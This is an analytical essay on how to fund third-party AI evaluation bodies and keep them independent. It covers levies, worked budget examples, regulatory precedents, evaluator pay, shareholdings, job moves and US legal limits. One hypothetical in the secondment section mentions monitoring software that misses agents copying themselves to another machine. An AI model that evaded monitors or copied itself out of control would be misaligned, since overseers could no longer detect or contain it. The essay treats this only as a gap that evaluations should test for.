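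The FASB's fight over stock options is a rough test of whether a compulsory fee mattered. In 1993 it proposed making companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have lowered reported profits. Companies lobbied hard, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution opposing the plan, and the FASB settled for encouraging the practice. In 2004, with its compulsory fee in place, it required the practice, even though the House had voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have blocked most of the rule. Secure funding may have helped, but so did the accounting scandals, which made the companies' case much harder to defend. In both fights the strongest pressure came through Congress, which companies can still lobby when a levy funds the FASB.

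In 2024, 8,706 companies paid a total of $42.9 million in fees, an average of about $4,900 each. The largest companies pay far more, but no ordinary payer could hurt the FASB by refusing to pay. The 2026 fee, about $29 million, covers just over half of a $55.3 million budget, and other income and reserves cover the rest.

The international board has never had a compulsory worldwide fee, because no government can impose one on companies everywhere. Some countries collect money for it through national levies, but it still accepts contributions from other sources, including the largest accounting firms. An international AI evaluation body would probably have to rely on the same mix of levies and contributions unless each participating government agreed to collect its share.

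## How much influence remains when a few labs supply the pool

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 brokerage firms, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy. If an average firm left, FINRA would lose about 0.03% of its members' regulatory fees. An AI body would start with far fewer paying members. If they paid equally, each would supply a third of the budget in a body of three, like the labs' planned SAFA, or 17% in a body of six.

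A lab that pays into a pool can no longer cut off one evaluator's fee, but if a large payer leaves, the whole pool shrinks. The pool's administrators know this, so some of the pressure moves from the evaluator to them.

### Dividing $300 million among six labs

The figures in this example are invented. Six labs fund a yearly budget of $300 million. Their combined revenue is $150 billion, so a levy based on revenue comes to 0.2% of it. In the last column, no lab may supply more than 25% of the budget, and the labs below that cap cover the shortfall in proportion to their revenue.

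| Lab | Yearly revenue | Equal shares | Revenue-based | Revenue-based, capped at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $50 million (16.7%) | $120 million (40%) | $75 million (25%) |
| B | $40 billion | $50 million (16.7%) | $80 million (26.7%) | $75 million (25%) |
| C | $20 billion | $50 million (16.7%) | $40 million (13.3%) | $60 million (20%) |
| D | $15 billion | $50 million (16.7%) | $30 million (10%) | $45 million (15%) |
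| E | $10 billion | $50 million (16.7%) | $20 million (6.7%) | $30 million (10%) |
| F | $5 billion | $50 million (16.7%) | $10 million (3.3%) | $15 million (5%) |

Equal shares make the body least dependent on its largest payer, but they cost Lab F 1% of its revenue and Lab A less than 0.1%. The revenue-based formula spreads the burden more evenly, but the body then relies on Lab A for 40% of its money. The cap is a compromise, though the four smaller labs pay 50% more than they would without it. With six payers, the cap cannot be lower than one-sixth of the budget.

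### The expected cost of a harsh report

The expected yearly loss from a harsh report is the lab's share of the budget, times the budget, times the probability that the lab leaves because of the report. Suppose membership is voluntary and a harsh report gives Lab A a 10% chance of leaving. Under the revenue-based formula, the body's expected loss is 40% × $300 million × 10%, or $12 million. The cap reduces this to $7.5 million, and equal shares reduce it to $5 million. For Lab F, the same probability under the revenue-based formula gives an expected loss of only $1 million, so the body's financial incentive to avoid offending Lab A is twelve times as large.

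An evaluator that works under direct contracts might earn $20 million a year, 60% of it from Lab A. A lab can drop a contractor more quietly than it can leave an industry body, so this example assumes a 30% chance that Lab A drops the evaluator. The expected loss is 60% × $20 million × 30%, or $3.6 million, which is 18% of the evaluator's income. If the $20 million came from the pool instead, Lab A would supply 40% of it and have a 10% chance of leaving. With any cut spread evenly by the administrator, the evaluator's expected loss would be 40% × $20 million × 10%, or $0.8 million.

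More than half of that improvement comes from assuming that labs find it harder to leave the pool than to drop a contractor. If Lab A were equally likely to do either, the evaluator's expected loss would be $2.4 million, not much less than under the direct contract. The calculation also assumes that the administrator stays fair under pressure. An administrator who feared losing $120 million a year could stop hiring the evaluator who had caused the trouble. If Lab B followed Lab A out, the pool would lose two-thirds of its income.

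### Compulsory levies, prepayment and reserves

A compulsory levy makes a lab less likely to leave the pool. If Lab A's only way to avoid paying is a lawsuit with a 1% chance of success, the body's expected loss falls from $12 million to $1.2 million.

Prepayment delays the loss. If every lab pays for three years in advance, a harsh report in the first year costs the body nothing until the fourth. But by the end of the third year, renewal is only months away and the full $12 million is at risk again. A rolling prepayment would avoid this. Each year, every lab would pay for the year furthest ahead, so the body would always have at least two years' warning before a lab's money ran out.

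A reserve gives the body time to adjust if a lab leaves, though it changes neither the chance of a departure nor the income lost. A reserve of one year's budget, $300 million, would fill the gap left by Lab A for two and a half years. A 20% surcharge on the levy would build that reserve in five years. The Fundraising Regulator oversees charity fundraising in most of the United Kingdom, and its *Annual report and accounts 2024/25* describes a smaller reserve of about six months' core spending. In the example, a reserve of six months' budget would cover Lab A's departure for 15 months.

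The Fundraising Regulator also has a stronger protection in the Charities Act 2016, which contains a power to make its levy on charities compulsory if the voluntary arrangement fails. If a similar law backed a voluntary AI fund, labs would have little to gain by leaving it.

### What all six labs would still want

Even if no lab can leave, all six can ask for a smaller budget. Halving it would save Lab A $60 million a year and Lab F $5 million. Prepayment protects only the money already paid, so the labs could still press for less in the next round. A large reserve might even help them argue that the body already has plenty of money.

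The labs would probably care more about the tests than the levy. Lab A earns its $120 million contribution in less than 18 hours. If a failed test kept a new model off the market for one week, and the model would have brought in a tenth of Lab A's revenue, the delay would cost the lab about $115 million. Avoiding one such delay would be worth nearly as much as escaping the levy for a year. Labs might therefore pay generously for a body with easy tests, so a large budget is weak evidence that the body is independent.

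Three existing bodies that depend on the industry or company they oversee give some idea of how this works in practice.

### Drug-review fees in the United States

Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help fund its reviews of new medicines. Kalkar and colleagues treat this as an established model for AI because the companies pay but the agency still decides.

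No single drug company has much control over the FDA's fee revenue. In the 2026 fiscal year, an application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million, roughly a third of 1% of that year's total prescription-drug fees. The company owes the fee when it applies, and the FDA keeps the money even if it rejects the drug.

The drug industry as a whole has much more influence over the FDA than any one company does. Fees of all kinds pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs and nearly half of its total budget. The law authorising the prescription-drug fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry and sends them to Congress. The best-known goals are to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. For most new drugs, these periods begin after a 60-day filing period. In 2017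 and again in 2022, FDA officials warned that they would have to start laying off staff if Congress missed the renewal date. The prospect of layoffs gives the agency a strong reason to reach a deal with the companies it regulates.

The deadlines helped patients as well as industry, since both benefit from quick decisions. The limits on spending are harder to defend. For the first ten years, the FDA could use the companies' fees to speed up approvals but not to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale, so that work depended on taxpayers. Some restrictions lasted until 2007.

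Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before an FDA review deadline had about five times higher odds of a later safety withdrawal than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data and said that corrected records gave a much weaker result. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems later. Hurried final discussions are a plausible cause, but difficult drugs may also take the longest to review.

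The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had also saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. By those estimates, patients gained overall. But Congress could have imposed the same deadlines on a fully taxpayer-funded FDA, so this research is evidence about deadlines more than about who pays.

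An AI body would face much tighter deadlines. Under Hassabis's 30-day window, an evaluator who found a worrying but ambiguous result on day 28 would have two days to investigate it, and the labs that paid for the body would be asking it to keep to the schedule.

### The British press regulator

Most large British newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which began work in 2014 after a public inquiry into phone hacking and other press misconduct. It regulates 1,879 titles from 102 publishers, according to the trade magazine InPublishing. The publishers fund IPSO through a separate Regulatory Funding Company.

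This arrangement protects IPSO fairly well from a single angry publisher. The Regulatory Funding Company's *Articles of Association* (2022) require its secretary to keep each publisher's fee secret, even from the company's directors. Publishers cannot get refunds, and a publisher that breaks its contract by leaving early still owes its fees. IPSO's *Scheme Membership Agreement* (2025) generally lets a publisher leave only after six years and then at five-year intervals, with 12 months' notice.

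IPSO does rule against large publishers. It upheld a complaint against The Sun over a column about the Duchess of Sussex that had drawn more than 25,000 complaints, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Press Gazette (2026) reported that IPSO found 12 breaches by The Telegraph in 2025, more than by any other news brand.

But publishers acting together have a great deal of control. They elect all of the funding company's directors, who set its budget. The directors must also approve any change to the Editors' Code, which contains the standards IPSO enforces. Independent members can hold no more than a third of the seats on the committee that drafts the code. IPSO can veto a change to the code but can't make one alone. To change most of its own regulations, IPSO needs the funding company's written consent and at least 66% of the votes publishers cast.

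Each publisher's voting power is proportional to its fee. Under the same rule and the example's revenue-based levy, Lab A's 40% would let it block any change by itself. Labs A and B together would have just over 66% and could outvote the other four. The 25% cap would prevent both outcomes. As a further safeguard, an IPSO proposal must also win 66% in at least two of three sectors (national newspapers, regional newspapers and magazines), but frontier labs don't divide as neatly into sectors.

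Critics say this control has made IPSO weak. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) found that IPSO had never fined a publisher or opened a standards investigation, its procedure for serious or repeated breaches. It also found that IPSO had upheld fewer than 1% of complaints in each of the previous three years. The Culture Secretary has raised similar concerns, according to the panel's *PRP statement on the Government’s Media Green Paper* (2026). The panel has a stake in the argument because it oversees a rival system of recognised press regulators, which IPSO has declined to join.

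The 1% figure makes IPSO look more lenient than it probably is, because most complaints describe nothing that could break the code. Among the 2025 complaints that IPSO investigated and ruled on, it upheld 53 and rejected 62. The absence of fines is harder to explain. IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million, but in nearly 12 years it had apparently judged no case serious enough for even a small fine.

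Money may be part of the reason. IPSO spent £2.93 million in 2024 and ended the year with reserves of about £438,000, enough for less than eight weeks of spending. An investigation of a large newspaper group could easily strain that budget. The membership contract provides for an enforcement fund, and national newspapers must guarantee a payment to it if IPSO asks, but the publishers' own funding company decides how much. The Independent reported that a five-year settlement announced in September 2024 protects IPSO's income from inflation and allows extra money for exceptional costs. IPSO announced the settlement along with an agreement to change its regulations. There is no evidence that anyone traded funding for rule changes, but because the same companies must agree to both, outsiders can't easily tell whether they did.

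Any publisher can leave IPSO on seven days' notice if IPSO applies for official recognition under a Royal Charter whose terms the industry has not accepted. The contract therefore lets publishers leave easily if IPSO invites outside scrutiny of itself, even though it makes leaving over an unwelcome ruling hard.

The Guardian, the Financial Times and The Independent never joined IPSO and still handle complaints themselves. *No Telegraph or Mail representatives on board of funding body* (Ponsford, 2014) reports that The Guardian had worried that the three biggest national newspaper groups would control IPSO. A voluntary AI body that gave its largest payers the most votes might lose smaller labs for the same reason.

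### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about which posts to allow on Facebook and its other platforms. Meta is the board's only major funder, so in the example's terms Meta's share is 100%. Meta tried to protect the board's independence by putting the money into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back what it has paid in.

The Oversight Board's trust began with $130 million in 2019, intended to last six years. Meta later committed another $150 million, according to the board. Kalkar and colleagues describe how board members are also protected by having contracts with the trust's company instead of Meta. A separate group of trustees, who serve fixed terms, must agree before anyone can end a member's contract.

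Those protections seem to have worked for individual decisions. In January 2021 the board published its first five rulings and overturned Meta's decision in four of them. Meta could not take back its money in response.

The trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board needs new money, and Meta decides whether to provide it. In 2024 the company committed at least $30 million a year for three years. Its latest top-up, in May 2026, was $13 million, according to Reuters, less than half a year's funding at the earlier rate. Paolo Carozza, the board's co-chair, welcomed the top-up in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, saying it would secure the board's operations through 2028.

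Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* gives a bleaker account, based on unnamed sources. Meta told board members that it might stop paying after 2028. It had already cut the board's funding significantly in 2026 and signalled more cuts for the next two years, and staff were preparing for more layoffs. If Meta had been paying more than the $30 million minimum, it could have made the 2026 cut without breaking its pledge.

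Platformer links the cuts to Meta's spending on AI infrastructure and its shift from human moderators to automated systems. None of these reports ties them to a particular ruling. An evaluation body could likewise lose a payer without having published a harsh report. The exit probability in the worked example is therefore too low, because it leaves out ordinary cost-cutting and changes of strategy.

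The board also relies on Meta to refer difficult cases and respond to its recommendations, and money in a trust can't guarantee that Meta will do either. The board may look for other funders. Platformer reports that one option under discussion is for the trust to set up a new organisation that does similar work for other technology platforms.

### Stronger firewalls and their cost

Experience with drug-review fees is a reason to keep the labs that pay for an AI evaluation body out of negotiations over its deadlines. The government supervisor could set the review period after public consultation, and evaluators could extend it when they found something they didn't understand. Labs would bear most of the cost of an extension. At the rate in the example, a two-week extension could cost Lab A $230 million, nearly twice its yearly levy, so the evaluator should have to give written reasons and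 a second team should check them quickly.

The levy should also continue at its old rate if Congress misses a renewal date. Hoefer wants any compulsory AI self-regulatory body to expire after five years unless Congress votes to keep it, which would give lawmakers a regular chance to close a bad one. But unless the levy continues automatically, every expiry date would give the labs the kind of bargaining power that drug companies have. Automatic continuation could, however, let a poor body survive for a while because Congress was too busy to act.

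IPSO's record is a reason to take away the payers' votes on standards, penalties and the enforcement budget. Labs could still comment on drafts. A formula could fix the size of the enforcement fund, so the body never had to ask the labs for money to investigate one of them. If the government paid for the standards, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, and writing them took 10% of the $300 million budget, it would pay $30 million a year. A voluntary body with these rules would have trouble recruiting labs, since IPSO's publishers kept control of the code when they accepted long contracts.

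An endowment would be the surest protection against what happened to the Oversight Board, but to spend $300 million a year at a 4% withdrawal rate, the body would need $7.5 billion, or 5% of the six labs' combined yearly revenue. An endowed body would also be hard to discipline if it became lazy or its tests went out of date, because nobody could cut off its income. A trust that always held the next three years' budget would need $900 million, or 0.6% of the labs' yearly revenue. It would give the body time to replace a lab that left, and the public would still have a chance to change or close the body if it did poor work.

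## Pay, shareholdings and careers of evaluators

A trust holding three years of funding would keep an evaluation body running after a lab withdrew, but it would not remove evaluators' personal interests in the labs they review. An evaluator might own shares in a lab under review or hope to work there next year.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses an invented family to illustrate the problem. A brother and sister found an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves and sets up an evaluation organisation, which the father's charity helps to fund. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, plus shares worth as much as those he gave up. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist of AEF-1, the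 evaluators' own standard, would catch any of these conflicts. A levy would have replaced the charity's funding, but the sister could still have offered her brother the job and shares.

### Whether a levy should match lab pay

Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a strong AI engineer. Pay at government institutes is usually no more than around $200,000. METR has advertised research posts at around $250,000 to $450,000, which is generous for a charity but less than half of Thomas's figure.

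The pay gap makes evaluators hard to hire and job offers from labs very tempting. An evaluator on $350,000 who moves to a $1 million job at a lab gains $650,000 in the first year alone. Labs can legally offer evaluators that much by hiring them, although they would not dare to offer it as a bribe.

A levy could pay for much higher salaries. Paying 100 technical staff $1 million each would take $100 million a year, a third of the hypothetical $300 million budget from the earlier example. The six labs in that example could easily afford this, but the salaries would be harder to defend politically. The PCAOB has just cut its chair's salary by more than half, and a body paying 100 people $1 million each would be even easier to attack.

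Matching the labs' pay would also let them decide how much the body spends, because they could raise salaries the following year. Much of the pay at labs comes as shares, which can multiply in value and which an evaluator shouldn't own.

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) for paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose a lot if dismissed for corruption. An AI evaluator's alternative employer is often a lab, so this would mean paying more than $1 million, which seems unrealistic. A more sensible aim is to pay enough that good people can afford to stay for several years, perhaps half to two-thirds of what a lab pays, and to deal with the remaining temptation through rules on shares and job moves.

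Better pay would also change who applies. Low-paid evaluation jobs tend to attract people with strong convictions about AI risk and people who want a year or two of experience before joining a lab. A body that relied on those two groups would have too few people who see evaluation as a good career.

### Staff on loan from the labs

Secondment, or borrowing engineers from the labs, is a cheaper way to get expertise. Thomas wants the body's permanent staff to report to its board, so that they become loyal to the body rather than to any one developer. He would use secondments for the technical committees that draft rules, to keep the committees' knowledge current.

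An engineer on loan from a lab usually expects to return to it. The lab will decide on their next promotion, and they probably still own its shares. Suppose Lab A's monitoring software reliably catches agents that delete their logs but often misses agents that copy themselves to another machine. An engineer from Lab A joins the committee writing a test of monitoring software, knowing that Lab A would fail a self-copying task. The engineer could help Lab A without lying, by arguing for a log-deletion task.

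Engineers borrowed from labs could safely suggest test tasks if permanent staff chose the final ones and kept them secret. But the engineers shouldn't help test any lab, because they might go easy on their own employer and would see a competitor's trade secrets.

Thomas also suggests that safety officers inside labs who sign off evaluations might need a licence from the standards body, which would make them personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another employer. The same licence would suit outside evaluators, because the risk of losing it for signing a careless report would give them a reason to resist pressure from a lab or their own boss.

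### Payment terms that protect findings

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks that evaluators accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. Such a promise needs to be backed by detailed contract terms.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the administrator of a pooled fund price an evaluation from the plan that the evaluator submits beforehand. The administrator would pay in stages, as the evaluator finishes collecting data, delivers evidence that others can inspect and submits the final assessment. It would accept the work only if properly certified people had done it and had followed the plan or justified any changes. A lab could not make payment conditional on the findings, and the evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

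The last rule is needed even though finding failures is the evaluator's job, because an evaluator who earned $50,000 for each failure could report one weakness as five, or spend the whole budget on trivial faults that are easy to find. Software companies do pay outsiders for each security hole they report, and this works well because the company only wants to find the holes. It would work badly for an overall judgement of whether a model is safe enough to release.

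When an evaluator is paid in stages, a lab can delay a payment by handing over data late. If $1.2 million of a $4 million evaluation fee is due once the evaluator has collected its data, a lab that delivers its logs two months late also delays the $1.2 million. A small evaluator might then accept weaker evidence to make its payroll. The contract should therefore treat the stage as complete when the lab misses its deadline, and let the evaluator report that the evidence never arrived.

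A fixed fee can also discourage an evaluator from investigating an unexpected result. Kalkar and colleagues would let the oversight body review a change of scope or budget when an evaluator needs more information, which is better than expecting the evaluator to do the extra work unpaid. Under a direct contract, the lab would have to approve and pay for further investigation of its own problem. A lab that hires its own evaluator could at least place the whole fee with a third party before testing starts.

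Gujarat's reform tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched repeat measurements, whether the readings were good or bad for the factory. Kalkar and colleagues propose encouraging accuracy through penalties and the prospect of future work. The oversight body would review a random selection of evaluations, as well as high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments.

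Complaints could make evaluators more lenient under this system. A lab will complain about a weak argument in a harsh report, but its staff have little reason to complain about a weak argument for a pass. If most reviews began with complaints, harsh evaluators would pay for most of the repeat work. A large share of reviews therefore needs to be random.

These terms must also cover individual employees. An evaluation firm could accept a fixed fee and still pay its managers a bonus for winning more business from the same lab. American rules forbid audit partners from earning bonuses for selling other services to the companies they audit, and an AI rule could do the same for evaluators.

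### Shares in the lab

Suppose an evaluation finds a serious fault, the lab delays its new model by three months, and its share price falls by 8%. The table shows what four imaginary evaluators would lose.

| What the evaluator's household owns | Amount invested in the lab | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A former employee's shares | $5 million | $400,000 |
| A spouse's shares from working at the lab | $2 million | $160,000 |
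| Shares bought on the stock market | $200,000 | $16,000 |
| $500,000 in an index fund with 3% in the lab | $15,000 | $1,200 |

The former employee would lose more by reporting the fault than many evaluators earn in a year. A shareholder also loses if the lab releases a dangerous model and has an accident, so owning shares gives some reason to be strict, though usually a weak one. If the fault has a 2% chance of causing an accident that halves the share price, the former employee's expected loss from ignoring it is $50,000, an eighth of the loss from reporting it.

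Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators recuse themselves if they or an immediate family member own the lab's shares directly. Recusal is simple in a large organisation but can be difficult in a small one. METR's team at Anthropic would lose a sixth of its members if one person had to withdraw.

Selling the shares, or divestment, removes the financial interest and keeps the evaluator available to assess that lab. But someone with large gains will owe a large tax bill when they sell. The US government lets its own employees postpone this tax if they are required to sell and they reinvest the money in Treasury bonds or diversified funds. Congress could extend that rule to the staff of an AI evaluation body.

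Rules on relatives' shareholdings need a sensible limit. Federal conflict-of-interest law counts shares owned by an employee's spouse and minor children, and exempts up to $15,000 of listed shares for most decisions about a particular company. A $15,000 holding would lose $1,200 in the example, which seems too little to affect anyone's judgement. The law wouldn't cover the sister in Bak-Coleman's story. An evaluation body couldn't force a sister to sell her shares, but it could also ask staff about the holdings of parents, siblings and adult children, and require recusal if it learned of a large one.

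Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 has made these rules more urgent. Before then, a ban on equity mainly affected former employees and private investors. Now evaluators and their spouses can buy Anthropic shares through ordinary brokerage accounts, so the body has to check those accounts. Index funds will probably buy the shares too, and a ban that covered those funds would rule out most people with a pension.

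The listing also makes it easier for former employees to sell their shares, by giving them a public market. They may have to wait, since agreements made before a listing commonly stop existing shareholders from selling for several months. Until they can sell, they should stay out of evaluations of Anthropic.

Insider trading is now a risk for embedded evaluators too, because they may learn of a model's delay weeks before investors do. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade on such information or to trade shares on a restricted list. Its definition of personal investments excludes index funds but includes prediction market bets, which can be on events such as a model's release date. An evaluation body should also include these bets in its rules. However, a trading ban would leave evaluators holding any shares they already own, so the body would need to ban holding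 those shares as well.

A lab's competitor can also own part of its evaluator. In November OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, according to Bak-Coleman. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but OpenAI could reasonably object to an assessor partly owned by its main rival, and a harsh report from Goodfire would be easier to dismiss.

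### Jobs at the lab

The best evidence on how the prospect of a future job affects evaluators comes from credit ratings. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated, comparing their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers, but there was no sign that they inflated their ratings of other companies. An agency's funding model can't easily explain this difference, because the agency had much the same financial interest in all of its clients.

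Evaluators can be lenient towards firms that might hire them, not only the one that eventually does. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The examiners were on government salaries, so public funding hadn't solved the problem. An AI evaluator who would be happy to work at any of three labs may similarly go easy on all three.

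The prospect of a better job can also make people work harder. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that rating analysts who moved to investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. An evaluator known for finding faults that others missed would presumably get good offers from labs too. The worry is therefore strongest when a lab is recruiting someone who is currently evaluating it.

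AEF-1 is weak on this point. Its checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the lab or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman notes that a person can truthfully answer no while holding a job offer. He says, citing METR's disclosures, that one evaluator on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was in talks about a job there. Nothing suggests that the talks changed the assessment, and METR deserves credit for disclosing them. But the American accounting profession's code of conduct is stricter. It requires an audit team member who is discussing a job with the client to tell their firm and leave the audit until the talks are over.

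The checklist also leaves out recent jobs. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report covering OpenAI; the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

A cooling-off period is a required wait between two jobs. Brundage and colleagues want one for people who move between labs and auditors in either direction. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act imposes one on accountants. An audit firm can't audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or similar officer worked for that firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year. A company that hires too soon loses its auditor, which is usually expensive and embarrassing.

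Copying that rule for AI could backfire badly, because a lab could get rid of a strict evaluation organisation by hiring one member of its team. A better rule would bar the lab from hiring that person and leave the evaluator in place. American bank supervision is a closer model, since an examiner who has led the supervision of a large bank generally can't take a job there for a year after leaving the regulator.

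A private evaluator would struggle to impose such a wait by contract. California, where most leading American labs are based, voids most agreements that stop people from taking a lawful job. Legislators would probably have to write the rule into the law that created the evaluation body.

The wait also hurts evaluators, whose skills can become outdated quickly. The body could partly compensate them by paying them for some of the wait. If ten of its 100 technical staff left for labs each year and each got six months' pay on a $500,000 salary, the cost would be $2.5 million, less than 1% of a $300 million budget. A lab could still promise someone a job in a year's time, so the rule would need to cover promises as well as start dates.

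### Friends and shared offices

SE Gyges quotes a disclosure in which METR wrote that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and thinks this understates the problem. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, as would one whose managers had such a history with the client's managers.

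SE Gyges's essay makes a fair comparison between METR and accounting firms. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two partners who had grown too close to executives at companies they audited, one of them romantically. But the essay goes too far when it says METR was never meaningfully independent. Friendship evidently didn't stop METR from publishing conclusions that Anthropic disliked. METR's staff currently judge their own ties, so Gyges's suggestion that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly is a good one.

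Friendships between evaluators and lab employees may influence evaluations more through shared assumptions than through favours. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between them, in a passage that Kalkar and colleagues quote. The two groups often have similar ideas about which AI risks matter, which could create an intellectual "monoculture". The centre is itself a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, so it is partly criticising its own colleagues.

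A monoculture can make evaluators too harsh as well as too lenient. A team that worries mostly about AI escaping human control might examine that risk thoroughly but hardly check whether a model gives dangerous medical advice. Recusing an evaluator wouldn't help, since the replacement would probably come from the same circle. In its letter, the Forum asks labs to host several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements, which seems more promising.

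Some ties between evaluators and labs are easy to reduce. A levy could pay for offices away from lab employees. The body could move embedded evaluators to another lab every few years, much as the US nuclear regulator has traditionally limited how long its resident inspectors stay at one power plant. It could also ask staff to report close friendships and past relationships privately to an ethics officer, who would decide on assignments. These reports should stay private because publishing them would be intrusive and would deter good applicants.

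### Who would be left to do the work

One objection to these rules is that they would exclude most of the people who can do the job. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned at a lab. Strict rules might leave the work to generalists who have no conflicts of interest but don't know where to look for problems. They would be easier for a lab to fool than an expert with a conflict.

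How many people the rules exclude depends on how broadly they apply. Suppose 200 people can test advanced agents, and 120 of them have worked at one of six labs in the past four years, 20 at each. If the body rejects anyone who has worked at any of these labs in that time, it has 80 people left. If it only bars people from evaluating their own former employer, it has 180 available for each lab. Under the second rule, someone from a rival lab may be biased against the lab they evaluate, but if they have sold their shares, the remaining bias is probably worth accepting for the larger pool.

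Rules on shareholdings should be the strictest, because evaluators can sell their shares but can't change where they have worked. Banning evaluators from assessing a lab while they are discussing a job there would exclude very few people at any one time. Rules on past employment and friendships should be more flexible, at least until more evaluators have trained outside the labs.

Medicine has a compromise for experts who have conflicts of interest but cannot be replaced. According to Bak-Coleman, American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines may discuss recommendations that affect a company they have ties to, but may not vote on them. Similarly, a former Anthropic engineer could explain to an evaluation team how the company's monitoring works and where it is likely to fail, then leave the room while the others decide what to report.

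## Can the levy be compulsory, and who must pay it?

Labs can create a levy by contract, as the clothing brands did, but SAFA's membership is voluntary, so it couldn't bill a lab that stayed out. Only a law can require a company to pay without its agreement. A law can also protect labs that cooperate on safety from claims that they are restricting competition.

### What competitors may agree

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a successful private plaintiff collects three times its losses. Competitors can safely share the cost of an evaluation body, as members of trade associations routinely do, but they take on legal risk when they agree how to act on its findings. If three labs promise not to release any model that fails the body's tests, a customer who wanted a delayed model could argue that the promise is an agreement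 to restrict supply.

Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous work. A decade later it upheld a verdict against Allied Tube, a maker of steel conduit for electrical wiring. The company and its allies had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The jury awarded $3.8 million to a competitor that made plastic conduit, before the award was tripled.

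An evaluation body run by independent governors would be less exposed to such claims than one whose members voted on each other's products. If a standards organisation notifies the government of its work, federal law also limits the damages it may owe, but not those its members may owe. Thomas therefore wants Congress to include an antitrust exception for safety coordination in any law that creates the body. Labs would need the exception most for the coordinated slowdown Hassabis has in mind, because that would be an open agreement to produce less.

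### The rule against private lawmaking

A compulsory levy raises a constitutional question if a private body sets it. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and courts have held that Congress can't grant private parties coercive power and leave them unsupervised. Lawyers call this the private nondelegation doctrine.

Two old coal cases show how much power over competitors Congress can give private companies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners, set working hours for competitors who objected. The next year Congress passed a law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, change or reject. The Court upheld that law in 1940, including a tax of 19.5% of the sale price of coal that only producers who declined to join the scheme had to pay.

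Recent litigation has tested how much supervision is enough. In 2024, at an early stage of a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member before the SEC reviewed the decision. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to Hoefer's article in the Washington Examiner. If AI law develops the same way, an evaluation body couldn't shut a lab out of the market over an unpaid levy until a federal agency agreed.

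The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a private body that writes and enforces safety and doping rules under the Federal Trade Commission's oversight. In 2022 an appeals court ruled against it because the commission could reject its rules but couldn't rewrite them. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. Appeals courts then upheld the authority's power to write rules but disagreed about whether the commission had enough control over enforcement, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider.

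They were to do so in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided days earlier. That case is the closest precedent for an AI levy. Telephone companies must pay a share of their interstate and international revenue, about 36% at the time, into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private nonprofit company estimates each quarter how much the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the rate. The challengers argued that Congress had given the FCC unlimited power to tax and that the FCC had passed this power to the private company.

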